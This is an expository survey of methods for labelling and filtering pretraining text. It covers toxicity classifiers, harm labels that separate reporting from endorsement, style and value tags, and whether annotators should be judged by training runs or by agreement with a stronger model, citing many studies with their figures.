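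Few FineWeb pages score above 0, so the researchers added more toxic text to the student's training data. The paper's appendix lists 30,000 FineWeb pages and 9,000 added texts, though its abstract gives a total of 10,000 examples. A third of the added texts came from 4chan, a lightly moderated message board, with 125 examples for each of 24 categories. The rest came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic statements, and Jigsaw, a public set of toxic comments. The additions give the student far more examples of abuse, but it may learn to treat a short, informal style as a sign of toxicity, because short, informal posts in this data are much more likely to be toxic than ordinary web pages are.

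The researchers also gave errors on unsafe examples more weight by multiplying the loss on every example that scored above 0 by a factor λ, which they set to 100 for the larger embedding models. This inflates the student's estimated odds that a text is unsafe, much as an enriched sample does. With λ at 100, the student classifies a text as unsafe once the real chance passes roughly 1%. The researchers accepted the false alarms because they mainly wanted to keep harmful text out of the part of the corpus they treated as safe. They also found that predicting the score as a category worked better than regression, the opposite of the result for medical text.

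They ran two annotators and used the higher score as the final one. The annotators were gte-base, a small embedding model that they had fine-tuned on the labels, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model that applied the rubric directly. They tested these and several alternatives against GPT-4o-mini's scores on held-out pages. The F1 column gives an average over the six scores, and the other columns give recall for pages that GPT-4o-mini scored at least 1 or at least 3.

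| Annotator | F1 | Recall, 1 or more | Recall, 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | – | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard | – | 10% | 26% |
| gte-base | 0.41 | 77% | 68% |
| gte-large | 0.45 | 89% | 66% |
| Arctic-embed-m | 0.40 | 80% | 57% |
| Arctic-embed-l | 0.44 | 88% | 54% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.39 | 92% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.33 | 90% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.35 | 89% | 52% |
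| Higher of gte-base and Qwen | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |

Older tools do badly here, but the comparison with Llama Guard is a little unfair because Meta built it to moderate conversations, using a definition of harm that does not include mild swearing or a mention of religion.

Taking the higher of the two scores can only raise recall, but the gain is limited because the models tend to miss the same pages. Alone, gte-base misses 32% of the pages that score 3 or more, and Qwen misses 48%. If their errors were independent, both models would miss 0.32 × 0.48 ≈ 15% of these pages, but they both miss 25%. The combination also has a lower F1 than gte-base alone, mostly because it gives more harmless pages a score above 0. The researchers do not report precision, so a developer can't work out from the table how much harmless text the filter would flag.

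Llama 3.1-8B has the best recall for pages scoring 3 or more, but only because it gives so many pages high scores. The researchers found that Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to text that GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers both scored 0. One such page, about a student who had built robotic sunglasses, opened with a joke about the sun as a "massive glowing ball sending radiation right at you". Llama gave it a 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A smaller Llama model gave a 3 to a page of local climate predictions, citing financial advice and harmful activity. The smallest Qwen model gave a 3 to Christmas worksheets for kindergarten children, citing illegal activity.

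The output format may have contributed to the over-scoring. About a quarter of the Llama models' answers broke the required format, so the researchers wrote the start of each answer for them. The models could then reason only in a short "reason" field. The over-scoring appeared after this change, but the researchers did not test whether the change caused it.

They used the labels for more than filtering. Llama 3.1-8B rewrote unsafe pages in a careful, educational style. It turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into moral lessons. The researchers put the warning token described earlier at 5% of positions in text that remained unsafe. During generation, their system can check how likely the token is to come next after each candidate continuation, and drop the half of the candidates where the token is most likely.

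To test the result, they gave each model some safety training, fine-tuned it on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training, and then sent it harmful requests. A model trained on the raw text complied with 38.8% of them. Training only on pages that scored 0 raised this to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20%, and the warning tokens lowered it to about 8%. The gains are large, but they come from several changes combined, so they are weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy.

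### Telling reports from endorsements

Mendu and colleagues use labels that separate reporting from endorsing. For each of five kinds of harm, a page is *toxic* if it promotes the harm or explains how to do it, *topical* if it discusses the harm without promoting it, and *safe* if it is unrelated to the harm. A tutorial on ethical hacking is topical, as the newspaper article would be, and a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic.

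Their teacher is GPT-4o with a long prompt called the Topical and Toxic Prompt (TTP). To test it, they first ran a deliberately over-inclusive prompt on a million Common Crawl pages, which left about 50,000 candidates. They then chose 491 pages to cover all the harms, along with some unrelated pages. Two specialists, each with more than five years' experience of such content, labelled every page. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa. They discussed the pages they disagreed on and used them to refine the guidelines.

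The student, HarmFormer, has 149 million parameters and reads the first 1,024 tokens of a page. It has a separate output for each kind of harm. Mendu and colleagues trained it on about 253,000 pages that TTP had labelled, after leaving out most of the safe ones. The figures below are for the toxic label.

| Kind of harm | TTP against specialists: precision / recall | HarmFormer against TTP: precision / recall |
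|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 73% / 61% | 59% / 44% |
| Ideological, such as misinformation | 80% / 57% | 64% / 57% |
| Sexual | 89% / 87% | 92% / 88% |
| Illegal activity | 77% / 77% | 77% / 75% |
| Self-inflicted | 59% / 83% | 88% / 88% |
| Any toxic content | 87% / 79% | 88% / 81% |

The bottom row looks healthy, but the top row is poor. Pornography has a vocabulary of its own, whereas a threat and a report of a threat use much the same words. Mendu and colleagues attribute TTP's weak results on hate and violence to what they call reporting pages, which describe a hateful statement or violent incident without defending it. The newspaper article is one of these. Most of HarmFormer's false positives are also reporting pages, partly because its teacher had already confused some of them with toxic ones. (The figures for self-inflicted harm are shaky, as the specialists' test collection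 had only 12 toxic pages of that kind.)

Topical pages are a bigger problem in a real corpus than in the test. The specialists' collection had 43 toxic and 59 topical pages for hate and violence. In FineWeb, TTP found about 3,000 toxic and 35,000 topical pages per million, a ratio of almost one to twelve. If those counts are right, a classifier that finds 61% of the toxic pages and wrongly flags just 5% of the topical ones would flag 1,830 pages per million correctly and 1,750 wrongly, for a precision of 51%. Quality filtering makes the ratio worse. FineWeb has a larger share of news, health and legal pages than raw Common Crawl, and topical pages make up 10.6% of it, compared with 3.4% of Common Crawl.

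The prompt also works much better with GPT-4o, the model for which Mendu and colleagues wrote it. GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages. With the same prompt, Gemini 2 Flash found 55%, Gemma 2 27B found 23%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. A developer who uses a published rubric with a different teacher model should therefore expect to test and rewrite it.

On 1,680 short texts that OpenAI published for testing moderation tools, TTP had 72% precision and 91% recall, while HarmFormer had 64% precision and 84% recall. The labels did not come from TTP, so these scores reflect TTP's errors as well as HarmFormer's.

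### Tags for style and sentiment

Harm labels usually lead to a decision about a document. Tone labels can also be part of the model's training text, as in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026). Mode collapse is the loss of variety in a model's output after it learns to follow instructions. If such a model is asked for a hundred stories, many will have similar heroes and settings. Mode collapse was generally worse in the larger models that Springer and colleagues tested.

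They split each pretraining document at its blank lines and had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, tag each chunk separately. The prompt suggests kinds of tag, including topic, style, sentiment, action and location, and the model chooses the most relevant. In the newspaper article, the paragraph with the threat might get the tag "sentiment:hostile", and the paragraph about the arrest might get "style:journalistic".

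The tags go directly before each chunk, so the language model learns to write tags and then text that fits them. Springer and colleagues also include the tags in instruction training but exclude them from the loss, so the model learns how to answer for a given set of tags without learning to prefer the narrower range of tags in the instruction data. When someone later asks for a story, the model might first write "location:Baghdad" and then set the story there.

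Springer and colleagues measured variety by having a judge model describe each story's hero, setting, genre and other features in single words, then computing the entropy of those words, which is higher when they vary more. Their largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, scored 8.56 before instruction training and 6.88 after ordinary instruction training. With tags, it scored 8.30, recovering about 85% of the loss. Average accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests was almost the same with tags (62.3%) as without (62.4%). The full gain required both training on tagged text and writing tags before each answer.

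It isn't clear how much the style and sentiment tags contributed, because the researchers did not test each kind of tag separately and, for creative writing, they emphasise topics, entities, actions and settings. They also did not measure how often the tags were correct. They argue that occasional errors do no damage because the method depends on the tags' variety, not on each one being correct. That is plausible for scattered mistakes but less so for systematic ones, such as a teacher model regularly labelling sarcasm as praise.

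They did all the labelling with the large model, whereas Madsen and colleagues trained a student to label tones. Tagging a corpus of about 60 billion tokens took three days on eight H100s, a day longer than training the 2.5-billion-parameter model. That is about 9.6 GPU-hours per billion tokens, 24 times what FineWeb-Edu's student needs. The same tags can be used for models of any size, so tagging takes a smaller share of the total compute when the model is large.

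### Values as rubrics

Whether a text is sexist depends partly on what the reader believes about men and women. *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values* (Bang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a classifier that takes both a text and a written value as input. A remark that nursing is women's work is sexist given the value "Men and women are equally capable for any role", but not given the view that biology suits women to certain roles. If the value is irrelevant to the text, the right answer is "not applicable".

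Researchers wrote 38 values in opposing pairs and had OPT-175B, a large model from Meta, generate texts to match them. Small models trained on these texts reached an accuracy of up to 74%, compared with 55% when OPT-175B labelled the texts itself and about 33% for guessing. Small models rarely outperform the larger model that produced their training data by this much. They probably did so here because models of that period were better at writing an example of a given label than at choosing the label for a given text. The approach makes the standard explicit, but a developer still has to decide which values to write down.

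Most other work uses an existing list, usually the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They include security, tradition, achievement and power, and Schwartz arranges them in a circle with related values side by side. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked 20 language models which value each of 1,000 short Russian texts expressed most clearly. The reference value was the models' first choice 68% of the time and among their top three 89% of the time. For the best model, Gemma-4-26B, it was the first choice 86% of the time.

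The models mostly confused related values, and some of these errors went mainly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the texts about universalism (concern for all people and for nature) as benevolence (concern for those close to oneself), but made the opposite error in only 2.9% of cases. Universalism was the reference value for 10% of the texts but made up only 5.8% of the models' answers, so a developer using these labels to measure the values in a corpus would find little more than half of its universalism.

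Real web text would probably be harder to label. The researchers used only the third of candidate texts on which two labelling models had already agreed, and they included equal numbers of texts for each value. Even so, two people who labelled the same text chose the same value only 62% of the time (kappa 0.58). This disagreement explains little of the models' errors, since their accuracy rose only to 71% on the 611 texts for which both people had confirmed the reference value.

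Forcing a labeller to choose one value also hides the fact that many texts express no value in particular. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a study of the morals that people and models draw from stories, reports that GPT-4o assigned none of the ten values to 35.9% of the morals that people had written, while Gemini assigned none to only 4.8%. A developer could therefore greatly change the apparent values of a corpus just by changing the teacher.

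A text can also be about a value while opposing it. The annotation guidelines in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) include the example "I never went to church", which expresses tradition while contradicting it. Annotators are therefore asked to judge separately how strongly a sentence expresses a value and whether it supports or violates that value. This is similar to separating topic from intent in harm labelling. A corpus filter that ignored this distinction would treat an attack on tradition and a defence of it as the same kind of text.

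*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) found low overall agreement among people who could give a post several values and rate the strength of each. The study collected 32,370 annotations of 5,211 social media posts from 1,079 people in the United States, using a newer version of Schwartz's list with 19 values. Everyone agreed that a post saying "Not every disability is visible!" expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but they were divided on whether it expressed humility. An off-the-shelf language model agreed with people even less than they agreed with each other.

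Another test on many of the same posts had a seemingly opposite but compatible result. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model predicted the annotators' average rating with a typical error (root mean square) of 1.45, compared with 1.74 for individual annotators predicting the average of the others. An average smooths out personal differences, so a labeller that gives moderate ratings can come close to it while matching no particular person well. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the developer wants the average reading. Epstein and colleagues did not want the average, so they trained a model to adjust to each person using a few of that person's ratings. People agreed with its predictions more than they agreed with other people.

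The values that teacher models express may also affect their labels. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 language models with about 95,000 respondents to an international survey, and found that the models' expressed values clustered in a much narrower range than people's. This is a reason to doubt that a panel of several models would reproduce the variety of human readings. It doesn't show that the models' labels are wrong, because a model can recognise values it doesn't express.

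Few people have used value classifiers on anything as large as a pretraining corpus, and nobody seems to have published a case of labelling a whole one for Schwartz's values. The same seems true of moral foundations, a rival list of five concerns such as fairness and loyalty. Researchers have trained moral foundations classifiers on human labels, as in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), but mostly to study social media and news. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) found that texts on which annotators disagreed made such classifiers worse. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora* (2024) left the study of values in language models' training data to future work.

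The nearest equivalents come from social media research. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) filtered out spam and impersonal posts and had a language model label a selection of the rest for Schwartz's values. They then trained a classifier and checked it on about 7.5 million posts. In *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (2026), the same researchers also transferred a language model's value labels to a small text-reading model. Epstein and colleagues mention an earlier classifier that other researchers ran on 11.4 million Reddit comments. Marin's starting collection has more than 1,600 times as many documents.

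The main difficulty in labelling text for values is finding reference labels that more than one teacher model, or more than one reader, would accept. Compute is probably not an obstacle, since a small student model would need about as much of it to label text for values as for quality.

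## The view that the pretrained model is the test

Reference labels that everyone accepts are hard to find, and some developers think they can do without them. They argue that the labels exist only to produce a better language model, so the way to judge an annotator is to train a model on the text it selects and test that model. On this view, fixing a wrong label wastes money if the error makes no difference to the model.

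The argument is most persuasive for quality, because there is no agreed truth for the labels to match. For example, the FineWeb-Edu rubric marks down a graduate lecture that the developer of a science model would want. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether data selection raises the best performance a model can reach or only reduces the data needed to reach it. They find that selection can raise the best performance only when the unfiltered text doesn't already match what the developer wants the model to do. Otherwise it can only save data. The same filter, with the same labels, can therefore be much more useful to one developer than to another.

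A training run also tests the selected documents as a set. Someone checking labels one at a time could find every label correct and still miss that the selected pages are all alike or too few.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public corpora and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The factor of 12 includes gains from wider web crawls and cleaner text extraction, so filtering accounts for only part of it.

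### Early versions of the test

Dimakis, Carmon and colleagues (2024) built a standard version of this test, DataComp for Language Models (DCLM). Every participant starts from the same 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and uses fixed training recipes and 53 evaluations, so entries differ mainly in the choice of data.

Kong, Gunter and Pang (2024), in *Large Language Model-guided Document Selection*, applied the same kind of test to a teacher model and a student model at Apple. Llama-2-chat 70B labelled extracts from two million documents yes or no for whether they were educational and engaging for a college student. The student, trained on those labels, then selected the top quarter of an 878-billion-token corpus. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on that quarter needed at most 70% of the computation to match one trained on the full corpus.

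They also compared students of three sizes by training a 1-billion-parameter language model on each one's selection.

| Student | F1 against the teacher | Language model's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | – | 48.6% |
| 85 million parameters | 0.78 | 50.7% |
| 302 million parameters | 0.81 | 51.1% |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.84 | 51.4% |

Agreement with the teacher ranks the students in the same order as the training runs do, so agreement, which takes less compute to measure, would have been good enough here. But the smallest student gives three quarters of the gain. Going from 302 million to 1 billion parameters adds 0.3 points, less than the 0.45 points by which results varied when Kong and colleagues reworded the teacher's question.

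A weaker teacher, Llama-2-chat 7B, output "yes" for about 98% of the documents, and the model trained on its selection did slightly worse than one trained without filtering. Checking the share of "yes" outputs would have caught this mistake without a training run.

### Generative curation

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for the view. Its method, GC-LLM, gives a large language model the raw HTML of a web page and a written specification of useful training text. The model either turns the page into clean text or discards it. This replaces the text extraction and filtering that developers usually leave to rules and small classifiers.

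From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, GC-LLM produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's own filtering pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA pipeline. DCLM is easy to beat on quantity because it and FineWeb-Edu achieved their benchmark gains by removing 90% of the data, according to Su, Kong and colleagues in *Nemotron-CC*.

Liang compared the resulting models by *bits per byte*, which measures how well a model predicts a text:

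bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ P(token | preceding tokens)

B is the length of the text in bytes, and the sum runs over its tokens. A model that gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next has low bits per byte. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and tested them on two evaluation suites. The models trained on GC-LLM's text had lower bits per byte than those trained on either baseline, by up to 12.9%.

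Filters usually trade quantity for quality, so an improvement in both is impressive. But GC-LLM also extracts the text differently, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better decisions about which pages to keep. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to do a similar job, then switched off its operations one at a time. They trained language models on the resulting text and scored them on 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. The score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell by 16.6% without extraction, which removes menus and other boilerplate, and by 8.8% without deletion of whole pages.

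### When the student beats the teacher

GC-LLM takes too much compute to run on the whole web, so Liang distilled it into GC-Cascade, which consists of fastText, a 26-million-parameter transformer and a 68-million-parameter BERT model. The cascade agrees with GC-LLM on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page. Liang used it to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

Models trained on the cascade's text did better still, lowering the best bits per byte that Liang observed by a further 5.3% to 9.1% at 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters. The cascade is therefore the better annotator by the training test, even though it gets one page in nineteen wrong and is the worse annotator if the teacher's decisions are the standard.

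The cascade's lower compute use could explain this gain, because it lets the cascade process far more pages than a large model can and so gives the language model more fresh text to train on. In that case, the gain isn't evidence that the cascade made better decisions than the teacher. People who hold this view would still count it in the cascade's favour, since using less compute makes an annotator more useful and measures of agreement don't include it.

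The student's disagreements with the teacher could also be improvements. Suppose the teacher misapplies its instructions to a random 5% of pages. A student that learned the instructions perfectly would agree with the teacher on only 95% of pages while being right about all of them. This holds only if the mistakes are random, because the student can learn to predict consistent mistakes and will copy them.

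The 94.6% agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of pages the teacher keeps. If the teacher and the cascade each keep half, kappa is 0.89. If each keeps a tenth, kappa is 0.70, and the teacher would have discarded more than a quarter of the pages that the cascade keeps.

In a more controlled comparison, Yu and colleagues replaced ReScraper's extracted text with text from Dripper, another small model, from which ReScraper had learned extraction. They kept the rest of the pipeline the same, and the language model's score fell by 3.6%. Yet OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had rated the two models' extractions almost equally. The difference is small and comes from one model size, and ReScraper had also learned from two other teachers. Still, it suggests that a student can outdo its teacher in ways that neither agreement with the teacher nor a stronger model's ratings will show.

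### Marin's thousand small runs

Marin goes further and uses training runs to judge how useful its quality labels are. Its pipeline, Datakit, first removes 2.33 billion duplicate documents, then any document that shares an exact 13-word sequence with the benchmarks. According to Held, it then assigns each remaining document to one of 40 topics and one of five quality bands, which makes 200 buckets.

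The developers did not assume that a higher band was always better. They trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the buckets and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the mixture. The simplest regression of this kind would be

performance = β₀ + β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β₂₀₀w₂₀₀

where each w is the share of training text from one bucket and the shares add up to 1. It would be a poor guide, because its best mixture always puts everything into the bucket with the largest β. A useful regression has to allow for diminishing returns and for buckets that work well together. There are 19,900 pairs of buckets and only about 1,000 runs, so the developers have to make simplifying assumptions about how buckets combine.

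Under this arrangement, the quality scorer can be less accurate. If it consistently puts useful forum posts in a low band, the small runs can show that the band is valuable, and the regression can raise its weight. But training runs can't separate documents that share a bucket. If the scorer puts sincere and sarcastic praise in the same bucket, the final model will be trained on both at the same rate, whatever weight the regression gives that bucket.

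### Filters that work for an unexpected reason

A filter can pass the training test without doing what its developers think it does. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that learn from a reference set instead of a teacher's labels. The reference set is a small body of good text, such as OpenOrca, a set of questions with answers written by language models. The classifier learns to tell this text from ordinary web text, and the developer keeps the web pages it scores as most similar to the reference set. DCLM's filter is of this type.

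They trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered at different levels of strictness. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simple school science questions, mostly rose as the filter became stricter. If the filter worked by finding text like the reference set, the models should also have become better at predicting the reference set. With every reference set except ARC-Easy itself, the models' predictions improved at first and then got worse. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted it less well than a model trained on unfiltered text.

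The reason lies in what such a classifier computes. If r is how common a kind of page is in the reference set divided by how common it is on the web, an ideal classifier gives it the score

score = r / (1 + r)

Suppose forum answers make up 10% of the reference set and 10% of the web, while worked physics problems make up 1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web. Forum answers have r = 1 and a score of 0.5. Physics problems have r = 100 and a score of 0.99, although the reference set contains ten times as many forum answers. A strict filter drops the forum answers, so the model gets worse at predicting them.

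Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing a reference set into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, models kept improving on the top tenth and became much worse on the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also the most similar to ARC-Easy.

They then built a reference set large enough to train on, by taking the fifth of the web text that a classifier scored as most like OpenOrca. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1%. A model trained on the top 1% of text selected by a second classifier, which was itself trained using this set, scored 53.8%. They conclude that quality filtering is mainly useful for removing bad text, not for finding a small subset of excellent text. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the higher-scoring model was trained on a top 1%. The experiments do show that these filters give higher scores to text that differs from ordinary web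 text, as well as to text that resembles the reference set.

This partly supports the view that the pretrained model is the test, because anyone who judged the filters by how closely their output resembled the reference set would have rejected the better ones. However, a benchmark gain doesn't show that the scores measure what their name suggests. This hardly matters to a developer who only wants to discard junk, but it does matter to one who also repeats the highest-scoring documents or writes the scores into the text as tags.

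The results may not apply to students trained on a teacher's labels. FineWeb-Edu's student, for example, wasn't trained to distinguish a reference set from web text. The gains from filtering with it could still come mostly from removing junk, but these experiments don't test that.

### What benchmarks miss

Some properties of the training text barely affect benchmark scores. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a Russian language model, describes an example from questions and answers that the developers took from a search system and added to the training text. Answers about a dead person's age always included the dates of birth and death, even though the questions asked only for the age. In one test, the developers showed the model an example that mentioned Pushkin's birth year and then asked how old Lermontov was, and the model gave Lermontov's birth year. They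 found this pattern by reading individual answers, and an average over thousands of exam questions could easily have hidden it.

Common benchmarks can also make different methods look the same. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) notes that earlier work found the popular tools for turning web pages into text largely interchangeable on such benchmarks, but reports that the choice of tool can matter a lot for particular types of content.

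Labelling errors are even harder to detect by testing the pretrained model when the property is rare. If an annotator misses half of the 0.3% of FineWeb pages that promote hatred or violence, the model's scores on science exams won't show it.

A fault in the filter can raise a model's benchmark score. *Gaperon*, a paper by Nathan Godey and colleagues, found that neural quality filters amplify benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in the training text. A filter that gives high scores to pages resembling exam questions will keep leaked test questions, and the model then scores higher because it has seen the answers. Marin's 13-word check catches exact copies but can miss reworded questions.

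People who hold this view can reply that these are arguments for better tests of the model. Yandex wrote its own benchmarks from its users' questions. Its developers also found that an earlier model, given the number of an article of Russian law, reproduced the text correctly only 6% of the time. After they expanded the legal text, the score on their law benchmark rose by 5 points in a small training run. Developers can test behaviour in the same way. Testing the SafeLM model, rather than checking labels, revealed the surprising result that training only on harmless pages made it comply with more harmful requests.

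Evaluating the pretrained model is a good check on any property that the developer has thought to test. It is less useful for properties nobody thought of, and after a poor result the developer still doesn't know whether to change the rubric, the teacher or the student.

### The cost of a full-scale test

Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, describes a small run that trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 65 billion tokens. It took 43 hours on eight GPUs and cost $998. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so we can scale this price to other runs. The two largest runs below use the sizes that NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* gives for tests of that dataset.

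| Test run | From | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters, 8.2 billion tokens | Yu and colleagues | $13 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, 28.8 billion tokens | Yu and colleagues | $160 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, 55.9 billion tokens | Yu and colleagues | $620 |
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | NVIDIA | $32,000 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | NVIDIA | $480,000 |

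Each figure is the cost of training one model. To compare two annotators at five thresholds each, a developer must train ten models, which costs about $4.8 million at the largest size, and more if the developer repeats runs to measure chance variation. On a benchmark of 2,000 questions, a model that gets 60% right has a standard error of 1.1 points, which is larger than many of the differences between annotators.

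Developers therefore rely on small runs, but the best filter for a small model is sometimes not the best for a larger one. Yu and colleagues compared the hand-written filtering rules of several corpora. With 400-million-parameter models, FineWeb's rules did best, scoring 0.147, while those of RefinedWeb, another web corpus, scored 0.126, below the 0.133 for unfiltered text. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, RefinedWeb's rules scored 0.253 and FineWeb's 0.230. The amount of text probably explains part of the reversal. FineWeb's rules left less text, so the larger model went through it 5.6 times, compared with 4.1 times for RefinedWeb's.

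Yandex similarly found that several methods for rewriting training text helped in small experiments but made no significant difference when combined or used at a larger scale. Results may not carry over between corpora either. Maini (2026) found in *Generative Curriculum Learning* that one method of ordering training text raised scores by 6 points on one corpus and lowered them by as much on another.

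One possible answer is to choose measurements that hold up better at small scale. Nait Saada and colleagues studied when training on cleaner text improves results even on dirtier text, and found that the pattern changed little between models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. But they made the dirty text by scrambling words, and text ranked by their quality classifiers did not show the pattern. Bits per byte changes more smoothly than the share of correct answers, so small differences are easier to see. But the text it is measured on matters. Yandex found that loss on held-out training text was a poor guide to how models would rank on benchmarks.

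Training runs also take little compute compared with some labelling. Yandex estimated that running an 8-billion-parameter classifier over its whole corpus would take more than 200,000 GPU-hours. Vergnes's training run took 344, so the same GPU time would be enough for nearly 600 such runs.

Yandex's choice of classifier also shows why the developers wanted training runs. Their two classifiers, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, got similar scores when tested on labelled pages. The developers then added pages to the training text that the larger classifier rated highly and the smaller one had rejected, and this gave the most consistent benchmark gains. The label tests alone would have given them little reason to use the larger classifier.

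## The view that agreement with a stronger model is enough

Training runs are a slow way to check an annotator that labels many properties at once. Idahl and colleagues built propella-1 to label eighteen properties, and testing each at a few thresholds would require training dozens of models. It is much quicker to have a stronger model label a few thousand documents under the same rubric and measure how closely the annotator agrees with it. Some developers treat high agreement as enough evidence that the labels are good.

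The advantages of checking against a stronger model are mostly practical. The propella-1 test needed reference labels for 3,000 documents and 17 properties, or 51,000 judgements. At 30 seconds each, these would take a person 425 hours, and nobody reads all 57 languages that propella-1 supports. The rubric is also about 8,000 words long. A model can receive all of it with every document, whereas a person has to remember it or keep looking things up.

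Models are also fairly consistent when they repeat a task, though the degree varies. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026), GPT-5-mini labelled the parts of worked solutions to school maths problems twice, and the two sets of labels agreed on more than 90% of tokens on average. In a small check in Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its verdict in 71 of 82 cases.

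Checking labels against a stronger model's is common outside pretraining too. In *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 sorts the internal channels of a language model into classes, and Claude Opus 5.5 supplies reference labels for a sample. Sonnet's labels match the exact class for 76% of the sampled channels and the broader family for 92%.

### How propella-1 works

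Eleven of propella-1's properties are ordered scales, such as educational value, commercial bias and depth of reasoning. Five allow several answers, including one with a list of 37 business sectors. The properties also include a yes-or-no question about personal information and a one-sentence description of the document.

Idahl and colleagues spent about two weeks refining the rubric on trial documents. The rubric gives examples and rules for borderline cases. It also distinguishes discussing harm from promoting it, so the newspaper report of a threat should count as "safe" or "mild concerns", not "harmful". If the report names the arrested man, the annotator should flag personal information, but naming the councillor is acceptable because councillors are public officials.

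Several frontier models labelled the training documents under the full rubric. Idahl and colleagues then fine-tuned three Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to reproduce the labels. Fine-tuning each model took a few hours on four H100s. The smaller models output JSON, and the software that runs them blocks any value the rubric does not allow. Their instructions are 800 tokens long, compared with about 14,000 for the frontier models.

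Some commercial models' content filters blocked the labelling of problematic documents, so people labelled a small number by hand. Without those labels, the student would have been trained on too few examples of the text that is most important for a safety label to catch. Refusals can also distort a test. Suppose 30 of 3,000 test documents are harmful and the reference model refuses to label the worst 20. If the developer drops those, the test measures safety labelling on only the ten mildest harmful documents. Running an open model on the developer's own machines avoids the provider's filter, although the model may still refuse.

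For the test, Idahl and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro's labels as the reference and left out the one-sentence description. They combined the other 17 properties into one score:

score = 11/17 × average weighted kappa + 1/17 × F1 + 5/17 × average overlap

Overlap is the number of labels that both models assigned, divided by the number that at least one assigned. If the student labels a page "news report" and "analytical" while Gemini labels it only "news report", the overlap is one half.

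The students scored 0.729, 0.737 and 0.779, from smallest to largest. The largest beat Gemini 3 Flash, a much bigger general-purpose model that had the full rubric. This is a good result for such a small model. The score combines three different measures, so 0.779 does not mean that the student matched Gemini 3 Pro on 78% of labels. Idahl and colleagues do not name the teachers. If Gemini 3 Pro was one of them, the student had an advantage over Flash, because it had learned from the model that supplied the reference labels.

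Idahl and colleagues assume in the propella-1 model card that Gemini 3 Pro's labels are the upper limit of annotation quality. Under that assumption, a student model loses points when it corrects one of Gemini's mistakes. The reference model also becomes outdated quickly. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Gemini 3 Pro*, ranks the model first of 147 at its release in November 2025 but 59th of 248 since then. Relabelling 3,000 documents with a newer model is cheap, and would reveal any of Gemini's errors that the newer model does not share.

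### Three billion annotations

Idahl and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter student on several major corpora and released just over three billion annotations, each covering all eighteen properties. Producing about 500 million of them took three and a half hours on 3,936 A100 GPUs.

The annotations make sources easy to compare. The student rated 21.4% of the German documents in FinePDFs as excellent in quality, compared with 2.4% of those in FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus. It rated 7.4% of the German documents in FinePDFs as having high educational value, compared with 0.6% in FineWeb-2.

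Idahl and colleagues also used the student model to label 10,000 documents from each of Nemotron-CC's five quality tiers. Higher tiers did better on average, but the "high" tier still contained heavy marketing, pages with little information and incomplete documents. A developer who wants to remove advertising therefore cannot rely on the tier alone. That conclusion depends on the student's labels, which they did not check against human labels. An advertisement can also be well written and informative, so some of these pages may deserve both a high quality score and a label for commercial bias.

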